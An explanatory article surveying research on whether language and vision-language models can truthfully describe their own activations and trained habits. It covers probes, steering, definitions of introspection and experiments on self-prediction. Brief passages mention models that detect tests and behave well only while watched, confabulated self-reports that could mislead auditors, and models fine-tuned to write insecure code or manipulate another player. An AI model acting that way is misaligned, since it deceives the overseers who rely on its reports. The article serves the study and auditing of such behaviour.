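# Whether language models and vision-language models can describe their own learned representations

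## What a model's representations are, and what it would be to describe them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well. The weights store what the network has learned about, for example, trees or French grammar. The trained network uses its weights to turn an input into lists of numbers, layer after layer, and the last list determines which words come out. A vision-language model works in the same way but accepts images along with text.

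Both kinds of model also produce sentences about themselves. A user who asks a chatbot what it was thinking about, or why it chose an answer, gets a fluent first-person reply. Whether that reply is true of the numbers the network was computing at the time is a factual question, since researchers with access to the network can record those numbers, change them and see what happens. But we need some technical concepts to say exactly what a true reply would describe.

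### A sentence inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Suppose the input is "The tree lost its leaves in". A program called a tokeniser splits it into six tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table. The list may have a few hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

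From this point on the model keeps one running vector for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as its input and adds something to it, in two steps. Attention works across positions: for each token it computes how much weight to give to that token and to the ones before it, and brings in information from them in those proportions. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, the rule for a layer is

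stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output.

The residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Information stays in it until a later layer cancels it out. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers exchange information through it.

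In the example, the vector at the last position starts with little information beyond the word "in". Attention can add information from "tree" and "leaves", and later layers can combine it into information about seasons. After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by another table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token (probably "autumn"), appends it to the text and runs again. A language model produces all its text this way, including its statements about itself.

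An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer and one position while it processes an input. Activations are computed anew for each input, whereas the weights stay the same. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a six-token input produces 576 activations of the residual stream.

### A photograph inside a vision-language model

Most current vision-language models combine a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, a layout that *LRCP* (2026) and *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) both describe. The vision encoder, a network trained earlier on images, divides an image into a grid of square patches and computes a vector for each one. The projector, often a very small network and sometimes a single matrix, converts each vector to the length that the language model uses. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens.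 The system places them in a sequence with the vectors for the user's question, and the language model processes the whole sequence with the same layers that it uses for text.

In the simplest way to train a projector, which *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes and uses, developers freeze the vision encoder and the language model and train only the projector on images with captions. Many systems go on to train the other parts too. Training adjusts the projector until the language model gives high probability to the right caption. This objective does not require the visual token for a leafy patch to resemble the vector for the word "leaf", or for any other word. Unlike a text token, which comes from a fixed vocabulary and has a spelling, a visual token is a vector with no corresponding vocabulary entry.

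*Encoded but Unused* (2026) explains that in most current models, visual tokens come before the question, and tokens cannot attend to later ones. The activations at the visual tokens therefore depend only on the image. The question tokens have to get visual information through attention, and the model starts its answer from the last of them. Information about the tree can therefore be present at the visual tokens but never reach the position where the answer starts.

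### When a pattern counts as a representation

People in different fields make claims of different strength when they call a pattern in these numbers a representation of trees. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts these usages into three levels. In the loosest, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A more demanding usage requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, or to be in a format that later stages could exploit, or both. The signals leaving the retina don't meet the format requirement, because they contain the identity of the object in view but need a good deal of further processing to make it explicit. The strictest usage requires the system to use the state, so that the state affects what happens later.

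A discussion of self-description should use "representation" in the strict sense, to mean a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and that later computation uses. A model that described information no later layer uses would not be describing a representation in this sense. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds a condition from the philosophical literature, that the model must be capable of getting the thing wrong. If a pattern appears for trees and also for lampposts in fog, one could say that it stands for "tree or foggy lamppost" and is never mistaken. The lamppost counts as an error only if we have some account of what the pattern is for.

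Many researchers look for such patterns in directions rather than in single entries in the list, because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. A concept direction is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to one concept, and researchers usually find it by subtraction. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, records a model's activation just before it answers the prompt "Tell me about" followed by some word, and subtracts the average activation for other words in the same prompt. If the word is "trees", the result is a vector for trees. To measure how strongly the concept is present in another activation, one multiplies the vector and that activation entry by entry and adds up the products.

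The method assumes that concepts correspond to straight directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces instead, and a direction that works may be only one of several structures the model uses to handle a concept.

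A probe, one of the two main tools for testing representations, is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. In a typical case, Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025, *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*) show a vision-language model a scene of coloured blocks with the question "The big brown shiny thing is in what shape?", collect the activations of one layer, and train a probe to output "cube". They also train a control probe on randomly shuffled answers. If the control did nearly as well, the main probe's success would reflect its own capacity to memorise.

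In steering, a researcher intervenes on a model by adding a concept direction, multiplied by some strength, to its activations while it runs, and then observes the output. If adding the tree direction makes a model that is writing about a beach holiday mention pines and branches, then the direction affects what the model writes.

Probes show what can be read out of a model's activations, but there is a long-standing worry that the model may not use that information. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts the argument that a probe's accuracy is no evidence either way about whether the model uses the property. Steering addresses this by changing the activations and checking for an effect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues from a philosophical perspective that if altering the pattern for a feature disturbs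 the behaviour connected with that feature, there is good reason to think the pattern helps produce that behaviour.

Interventions also have limitations. A steering vector may change several features at once, or affect the output through a path that the model does not normally use. Removing a pattern may leave the output unchanged because the model stores the same information elsewhere, so a null result does not prove that the model was not using the pattern.

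### Four things a model might describe

*Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) separates self-descriptions of a model's behaviour, meaning its observable outputs, from those of its internal mechanisms. That division needs refining here because much of what sounds like self-description ("I see…") is about the input, and a model's internals include both what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights, and its current activations.

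| What the sentence is about | An example | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| The input | "The photograph shows a tree." | There is a tree in the photograph. |
| The model's own behaviour | "I usually name the largest object first." | A count of its answers bears this out. |
| What training taught it | "My training taught me to pick the cheapest house." | Training instilled that habit. |
| Its present activations | "A pattern for trees is active in me and is shaping this answer." | The pattern is there, and changing it would change the answer. |

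Behaviour and the effects of training overlap, but they differ in some important cases. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) build models with implanted habits. One habit is to introduce errors only when a user asks for spelling corrections. Someone who never made that request could watch such a model for a month without noticing the habit. It would still be in the weights, but on most inputs there may be no sign of it in the activations.

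A model can also make a true statement about itself without any access to its internal states. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". The model may say this only because its training included that fact, much as a person can know their blood group from a card.

The same thing happens with sentences about images, where it is harder to notice. Suppose a vision-language model receives the park photograph and outputs "I see a tree". This is true of the photograph, but as a description of the model's representations it means that some pattern in the activations stands for trees and led to the word, which could be false for several reasons. The user may have asked "What kind of tree is this?", so that the word came from the question. The activations may hold a pattern for parks, and the model may have output "tree" because captions of parks tend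 to mention trees. Or the pattern that led to the word may respond to leafy texture, and would respond just as well to a hedge.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. If the model is shown the lamppost in fog, the pattern it uses for trees might become active and produce the same words, "I see a tree." The sentence would then be false of the photograph but true of the activations. People ordinarily check such sentences against the picture, which shows only whether they are true of the picture.

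### Three ways of getting a description

The easiest way to get a description of a model's representations is to ask the model. Its answer is a self-report, which anyone can obtain without access to the weights. But Barez and colleagues point out that training rewards fluent and helpful text, and that the training data contain many examples of people explaining their own reasoning. A model can reproduce the form of such explanations whether or not they fit its own computation. A fluent description that is false, or that has no causal link to the state it is supposed to describe, is a confabulation.

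Developers can also train a model to explain itself. This requires examples for which they already know the right answer, and one way to get these is to create them. Shenoy and colleagues take a base model, make many variants, each with a known habit, and then train a single small set of extra weights that, when added to any variant, makes it state its habit. Li notes that training a model to describe itself changes the model, so descriptions that were accurate before training may no longer be accurate afterward.

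The remaining way is to leave the model as it is and have a second model, called a verbaliser, translate its activations. In LatentQA, a method that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers record an activation while the target model processes an instruction, such as one to reply with a touch of triumphant hubris. They pair the activation with a question about how the assistant will respond and the correct answer, then train the verbaliser on many such triples until it can answer questions about new activations. A related design, the natural language autoencoder, adds another model that tries to reconstruct the activation from the verbaliser's text. The verbaliser is usually a copy of the target with extra training, so the distinction between a model that explains itself and a model that another one explains is less sharp than it sounds. A verbaliser may also fail in its own way, by inferring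 the original input from the activation and then producing a plausible guess about anyone reading that input.

Auditors, who examine models for hidden or harmful behaviour, have the most immediate use for descriptions of a model's representations. Outputs alone give them limited evidence, because a model may detect a test and behave well only while it lasts, and two models that give the same answers may compute them differently. A true description could reveal this quickly. But the descriptions also need to be tested for reliability, because a convincing false one may lead an auditor to approve a model that should have failed.

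## What makes a self-description reliable and not merely plausible

A language model can easily give a convincing but false description of itself. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Other items on the list may be true. The poem does rhyme in couplets, and some of the model's activations may well have represented trunks and wrinkled hides. But the model could have copied such a list from human writers in its training data, and would probably have produced much the same one whatever its activations had been, so even the true items are not evidence about those activations.

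### Accuracy and causal dependence

A self-description is accurate if it matches the model's actual state, and causally dependent on that state if a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its training included that fact is accurate, but its description doesn't depend on its architecture. If a model's stated confidence rises and falls with its real chance of being right but is always thirty points too high, the description depends on the state but is inaccurate. A reliable description is both accurate and causally dependent over a range of cases, since a single true report could be luck. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call these two properties faithfulness and grounding, and consider them sufficient for introspection.

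Measuring the accuracy of a self-description requires an independent way to determine the internal state it describes. Atkinson and colleagues do this by training a known state into the model. They train it to make choices for invented characters, each with a fixed formula. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses washing machines by weighing noise, price and three other attributes. The training data include the choices but not the formula. The researchers then ask the model, in a fresh conversation, how heavily it weighed each attribute, and correlate its answers with the weights its choices imply.

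Causal dependence is harder to establish, because a model might choose by one mechanism and draw its description from a separate source that happens to agree. To test for this, the researchers compared 32 pairs of models. In each pair, both models chose well, but only one described its weights accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the newly trained parameters contributed to its choices and to its descriptions, then measured how similar the two patterns were. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns, similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

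The two groups' scores overlap, so the measure cannot be used to tell whether an individual model's self-description is reliable. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which describes itself correctly through a mechanism unrelated to its choices. Such a model would pass every test of accuracy until something changed its choices without changing its description.

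### A model that guesses its own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan define introspection in nearly the same way. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They call this definition lightweight, and their main example shows how broad it is.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. The user sets this number, and the model has no direct access to it. The program divides the model's scores for possible next tokens by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most probable token, while at a high one it picks unlikely tokens more often. At 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, remarked that this was simple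 and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote of hordes stampeding for love "hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence led the model to the right answer, so the state helped cause the report.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that introspection requires privileged access as well as a causal link between an internal state and a correct report of it. If someone takes a sleeper's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake, the sleeper can correctly say whether they have a fever. Their report has a cause in their own body, but it isn't introspection, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too. Under the paper's definition, a model introspects when it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than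 any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. A model that could report its temperature setting from its own internals would qualify if an outsider needed a probe that took more computation to find it.

They also tested the accuracy of the temperature reports by having four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than another model judging the same sentence, and neither beat guessing. This is a stronger objection to the elephant example than the thermometer is. A report that follows the style the user asked for is inaccurate, so in these models it fails the lightweight definition as well.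 Comșa and Shanahan, however, offered their examples to clarify a concept and left the measuring for later work.

Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness requires a model's report about its own state to be accurate and to depend causally on that state. It also requires internality, which means that the state's influence on the report must not pass through text the model has already written. This excludes a model that notices from its own strange replies that a user has talked it out of its safety rules. The model has learned something useful, but any reader could have learned it the same way.

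Privileged access is harder to establish when the outsider is allowed more. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) allows the outsider only the model's input and output texts. Song and colleagues allow any method that takes no more resources than the model's own. The washing machines show that these standards can give different results. An outsider who sees only the question asking for Gregor Samsa's weights can't work them out from it, so an accurate answer looks privileged. But an outsider who can also question the model can have it make some choices and calculate the weights from them. Atkinson and colleagues did this from 16 choices per character, whereas they averaged 24 self-reports to get the model's own account. By Song and colleagues' standard, the self-report probably has no advantage here, even though it is accurate and may well be causally dependent.

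### Reading a state and representing it

Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model naturally begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The report is accurate and causally depends on the model's internal state, and no earlier text revealed the answer. Lindsey, who devised the example, still does not count it as introspection, because the model registered nothing about its state before saying the word. Lindsey therefore also requires metacognitive representation, meaning that the model must internally represent the state itself, as something like "a thought about love", and its report must come from that representation.

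Lindsey does not demonstrate such representations directly, but tests for them by asking the model whether it notices any unexpected thought. A tendency to say "love" does not by itself make the model answer "yes" to that question.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. It must require privileged access, so that cues in the input are not enough to pass it. It must also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about another of its own representations. They set both conditions because a language model uses its activations for everything it does, so a task that draws on them need not involve introspection.

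Sentiment analysis is their simplest example. A model that labels a film review as negative derives the label from its activations, but nobody considers this introspection, because the activations and the label are both about the review. Adding the words "my internal state is" before the label would produce a self-report that meets the lightweight definition, with no relevant change in the computation.

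Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of an activation (its length as a vector) exceeds a threshold. If steering lengthens the vector, the rule's report will usually be correct, and it will be caused by the steering. An outsider who saw only the text could not match its accuracy. Yet the rule only checks a number against a threshold, and nothing in it represents an activation as an activation.

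The last hard case is a model that predicts its own behaviour by simulating itself. If asked whether its answer to a question would begin with a vowel, it can compute the answer silently and check the first letter. Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation would explain why the models that Binder and colleagues trained predicted their own outputs better than other models could. Such a model has privileged access to its answer, but it has only answered a question and inspected the result.

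| Case | Accurate and causally dependent? | Independent of the model's earlier text? | Better than an outsider? | Second-order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing temperature from its own sentence | Only if style follows the setting | No | No | No, temperature is not a representation |
| Sentiment label worded as a self-report | Yes | Yes | No, anyone can read the review | No |
| Norm threshold | Yes, while only steering raises the norm | Yes | Yes, unless the outsider can read activations | No |
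| Silent self-simulation | Yes, if the simulation is faithful | Yes | Yes, unless the outsider can run the model | No |

Introspection in the strong sense requires all four properties, while a weaker sense requires only the first three. The strong sense is hard to test, and Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct criterion for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They suggest that better evidence would be a representation of "my processing is abnormal" that responds to many kinds of abnormality and that later computation uses, for example to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to distinguish what this representation stands for from the cue that triggers it, by raising the norm without intervening and by intervening without raising the norm.

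In a similar test, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to say at which of ten positions in a text they had added a concept direction (*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*). When the researchers instead added random directions of the same size, the models located them less often than chance. So these models do not simply react to the size of the change, though they may still be using a more selective anomaly detector. Zou and colleagues argue that noticing an anomaly would still count as introspective access, as long as the report depends causally on the change, does not pass through the model's own text, and does more than put the change directly into words.

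### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Experiments in which researchers steer a model and ask whether it notices at least establish privileged access. Singh and colleagues accept this, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) treats Lindsey's results as demonstrating it. With other designs, researchers can easily believe they have established privileged access when they have not.

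Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed a technique from neuroscience called neurofeedback, in which people see a live readout of their own brain activity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, first-person sentences describing decent and wrong acts from a dataset about everyday morality. For each sentence, they recorded the residual stream at one layer and averaged it over the tokens to get a vector h. They then scored the sentence by the dot product d · h, which measures how strongly a fixed direction d is present in h. They labeled high-scoring sentences 1 and low-scoring sentences 0.

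The model was given a series of labeled sentences, followed by a new sentence whose label it had to supply. Each label described the model's activations, but the model was given no explanation of what the labels meant.

Some prompts used the direction a probe had learned for telling moral from immoral sentences. Others used principal components, which are directions ranked by how much of the variation in the activations each accounts for. The model's accuracy rose with more examples. It was highest on the morality direction, and higher on the leading principal components than on later ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the model can monitor its own activations, but only within a "metacognitive space" much smaller than the full range of directions.

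The model may have learned the pattern from the sentences alone, without introspection. If the direction separates moral from immoral sentences, most sentences with one label are moral and most with the other are not, so a reader who saw enough examples would also notice the pattern. The model did best on the most meaningful direction, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits introspection.

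Singh and colleagues tested the more mundane explanation on the morality direction by randomly shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The probe then learns an arbitrary direction in the model's activations, unrelated to morality. A model that could read those activations should in principle still be able to learn the new labels, but accuracy fell to near the majority baseline, the score from always giving the more common label.

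For the principal components, they measured how well the labels can be predicted from the input alone. They averaged the vectors that the model looks up for a sentence's tokens before any layer has run, and trained a linear probe on these averages to predict labels that came from deeper layers. The averages contain none of the model's own processing and don't preserve word order. With the same number of examples, the probe matched or beat the model at predicting the labels. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

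The input-only probe shows that one can solve the task without privileged access, so success does not establish introspection. The probe does not show how the model solves the task. The shuffled labels are better evidence on that point, because the model failed when only its activations could have helped. But an arbitrary direction is hard to learn from fewer examples than the activation has entries, even for a model with full access. Singh and colleagues repeated the shuffling with a Qwen model that could take in enough examples, and accuracy was again low. They do not rule out that some version of the experiment could work.

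In a related study, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a model read a false answer in its prompt, such as Rome instead of Paris, and the labels measured how strongly the true and false answers each figured in its activations. Probes that saw only the initial vectors for the two names again did as well as the models or better, in one comparison by 0.57 to 0.48. But the researchers also injected a state that encoded the false answer while leaving the text unchanged, and took the resulting shift in the models' reports as support for monitoring. Singh and colleagues respond that if a model works out the label from the names, disturbing its representation of a name will also disturb the label. The intervention does establish that the reports depend causally on the activations, but it leaves open whether the models represent anything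 about those activations.

Aoki and colleagues redesigned neurofeedback so that the text would provide no clues. They had models repeat one fixed sentence while trying to raise a score computed from their activations, and found no reliable effect in four models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), by contrast, reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning the ways they are disposed to respond, based on a benchmark meant to exclude inference from outside. But it defines introspection as latent reasoning over one's own policy, and silent self-simulation would seem to meet that definition.

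### How much introspection a useful report needs

Singh and colleagues set a strict standard because they want to know whether models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own states. Someone who only wants to use a self-report may not care whether they do. Singh and colleagues mention the bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes, and say that calling it a representation of temperature adds little. Perhaps it does, but the strip still makes a good thermometer. Similarly, if a model reports that it penalises noisy washing machines, and would give a different report if it didn't, a user can act on the report whatever mechanism produced it. Atkinson and colleagues in effect take this position.

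Tests establish the accuracy of a model's self-reports only for the conditions tested. Suppose a model reports steering whenever its activation vector is unusually long. Its reports are correct as long as only steering lengthens the vector. If an unusual prompt can lengthen it too, the model will report steering that never happened, and a user who had checked the reports only on ordinary prompts would have no warning. Second-order computation, in which the model represents the intervention itself, can therefore matter in practice because it should be more accurate in untested conditions. Testing the reports in new conditions, where possible, would settle the question more directly.

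Some philosophers object that even the strict tests leave out what makes introspection special. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* argues that current models cannot introspect at all. On this view, introspection needs a subject that persists through the process, and a chatbot has none, since successive steps of one conversation may run in different data centres and the "I" in its replies is more like the narrator of a fictional diary. Zakharova also appeals to immunity to error through misidentification: a person who introspects a pain cannot be wrong about whose pain it is. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence lacks this immunity, because the same evidence would equally support a judgement about another model. Even if neither argument holds, Zakharova thinks the lightweight account is too broad, because it includes many self-regulating systems that plainly do not introspect.

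The point about misidentification is strong against the elephant sentences. It is weaker where researchers alter the activations and keep the text fixed, because the model cannot then be relying on public text. The argument about the subject does not depend on any experiment, but it also does not answer the practical question. Zakharova grants that one can imagine a system that reports reliably on its internal states. An auditor could use that system's reports while accepting Zakharova's name for this ability, functional self-monitoring.

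An auditor looking for a model's hidden habits needs self-reports that are accurate when tested on models whose habits are already known, and that depend on those habits closely enough to change when they do. The model can infer a habit from its own earlier text, as long as the inference is right. A developer deciding whether to ask the model or use an outside method should apply the computational standard of Song and colleagues, because a self-report is of little use if an outsider could match it with the same amount of computation.

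Researchers who want to know whether a model can describe its present activations must also rule out the possibility that it inferred the description from its own text, and run controls like the input-only probe. Otherwise they may conclude that the model read its activations when it only read the prompt. People who cite self-reports as evidence of self-awareness also need to show second-order computation. The threshold rule would be a serious problem for them, because it produces a true sentence about the system's internal state without representing that state.

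## Whether models can state what training has taught them

Training gives a model habits, rules and facts that the training data never states explicitly. To test whether the model can put them into words, researchers usually fine-tune it (train it further) on a narrow set of examples. They choose examples that share a feature the text never mentions, then ask the model about that feature in a new conversation. The examples don't appear in that conversation, so the model can't work out the answer by rereading them.

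### Rules that no document states

An early experiment of this kind tested whether models could state facts about the world, rather than about themselves. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances from well-known cities to five cities labelled only with code numbers. A typical document gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. No document identified City 50337 as Paris, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the models couldn't infer the answer from a nearby city. When asked which city a number stood for, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average.

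Other models learned 19 simple functions, each with a meaningless name, from individual input-output pairs. They could write a definition, such as x + 14, for most of the functions, and in a further test they handled constants as large as 883. They struggled with more complex functions that combine multiplication and addition. Some correct answers could have been luck, since a model may write "x + 14" whichever function it is asked about, so the researchers measured how often it gave the same definition for the other names. The fine-tuned models beat that baseline.

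They also gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, with no fine-tuning, and it did worse. This suggests that fine-tuned models work out the rule during training, rather than recalling the examples and solving the puzzle when asked.

In the task closest to self-description, the functions had no names. Each model learned to apply one of two functions at random, and then had to pick the right pair from a list. The pattern existed only in the model's own behaviour. The models beat the baseline, but their scores were still low.

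*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these results with later ones on models that describe their own habits. In both, the model infers a common pattern from many training examples. On this view, "I take risks" is the same sort of conclusion as "City 50337 is Paris", except that the first is about the model itself.

### Describing a taste for risk

Betley and colleagues (2025) did the best-known of the later experiments. They fine-tuned models to make risky choices, such as taking an even chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. Lindsey recounts that such a model answered "Risk-seeking" when asked to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries. Models that learned to write code with security holes described their code as insecure. In a third set-up, models learned to manipulate another player into saying a target word, such as "ring", without using it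 themselves.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three on open models of 9 to 32 billion weights, and asked how small a change would produce the effect. They left the original weights alone and added a small trainable part to one matrix W in one layer. For an input vector x, the layer then computes

output = Wx + c · B(A · x),

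where A and B are vectors that training adjusts and c is a constant. Since A · x is a single number, training can only make the layer add more or less of one fixed direction, B. In a further test they removed the trained part and simply added a fixed vector to the activations. They had optimised this vector to make the model produce the answers in the training set.

They then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that described the trained behaviour.

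| What the model learned | Full adapter, all layers | One direction, one layer | Fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Target word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Target word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

As a check, they applied vectors from the risk experiment while asking about code, and vectors from the code experiment while asking about risk. Only 10–22% of the answers then matched, so the vectors don't just make a model report whatever behavior the question mentions.

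The risk and code vectors were also close to perpendicular. Bozoukov and colleagues take this to mean that self-awareness is specific to each domain, and perhaps reflects separate "personas" rather than one general ability. That doesn't quite follow, because the vectors come from training on different behaviours, and one would expect them to differ even if a single mechanism let the model describe all such behaviours.

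### Reporting the weights behind a choice

A model that has to call itself either risk-seeking or risk-averse will be right half the time by guessing. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made guessing much harder. They used the design that Atkinson and colleagues later used for Gregor Samsa's washing machines, in which a model learns from choices alone and then reports the weights behind them in a separate conversation. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between condos. Each decision-maker had five random weights between −100 and +100, one per attribute, and preferred the option with the higher total

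w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅,

where the a's are the option's normalised scores for floor area, ceiling height and so on. Macbeth was as likely to hate high ceilings as to love them.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per decision-maker. The learned weights, estimated from new choices, matched the intended ones well (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). The weights the models reported correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. As a control, the researchers asked the original models the same questions. Their answers correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo does not explain the result. Still, even for GPT-4o, the reported weights account for less than a third of the variation in the learned ones.

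Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to give correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to 0.80, the highest that the paper cites for people. The training also raised the correlations for decision-makers who never appeared in the fine-tuning, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

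This last result matters most for practical use because nobody implanted those preferences, but it is also less certain. The weights were no longer random, so a sensible guess about Jean Valjean's taste in cereal could match the model's choices simply because the same common sense produced both. A second model given the same training in reporting would have been a useful comparison.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

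In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model on 30,000 questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations, and a second model on the same kind of facts about the first. If the first model relied only on its training examples, the second should have predicted the first model's behavior as well as the first model did.

Each question was about a property of the output the model would produce. For example, if a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", it should reply "u" when asked for the second character of its output. Asking for the whole output would have been too easy, since the model could ignore the question and just continue the text.

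Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time on kinds of text that the training had not included, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, correctly predicted Llama's behaviour 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

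After training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues also changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. Its predictions had at least partly followed the change, which would not have happened if it had only memorised facts about itself.

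The ability was narrow, however. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training, they still failed to beat that baseline at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. This fits self-simulation, since a model can't compute a whole story before producing its first word. The models also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answer, which is one of the more useful questions. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

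Comparing two models as different as GPT-4o and Llama is also a problem. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that each model may predict itself better than the other does simply because the two are dissimilar. They looked for a self-prediction advantage that remains when the two models are nearly identical.

Their subject was grammar, where a model's knowledge shows up in the probabilities it gives to sentences. Take a pair such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". For each pair (S₁, S₂), the direct measure of a model's preference is

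log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The researchers compared each model's direct preferences between sentences with the preferences it stated when asked which of two sentences is better English, or whether a sentence is acceptable. They then calculated how well one model's stated preferences matched another's direct preferences for every pairing of 21 open models. Some of these were the same model trained from different random starting weights. If a model has access to its own grammatical knowledge, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a version trained from different starting weights.

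Once the researchers accounted for how similar two models were, a model's stated preferences predicted its own direct preferences no better than they predicted another model's. The models understood the question, since they did well at telling good sentences from bad by either method. But the two methods often disagreed on particular pairs, and the correlation between stated and direct preferences never rose above 0.25, even within one model. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result, even on nonsense sentences with no right answer for the models to agree on.

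Song and colleagues gave their models no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models showed little ability before such training, so the finding doesn't contradict the one about hypothetical questions. It does undermine the habit of asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical and treating the reply as evidence of what it has learned. The reply may draw on rules from grammar books and teachers, while the model's own sentences follow other patterns.

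Newer models may do better without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* tested systems including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on tasks such as predicting the fifth word of their next reply. On average, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02). The models compared were again quite different from one another, so the objection about similarity still applies.

The same benchmark tested whether GPT-5.2 could predict, without reasoning in writing, which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its snap judgements were. That could be self-knowledge, or the request to predict may just prompt a more careful answer. The researchers' analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, lends some support to the second explanation. When asked to predict its own choice, Qwen3-32B spread its attention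 more widely over the text of the dilemma, which the researchers think leads to a broader analysis.

### Asking for the steps

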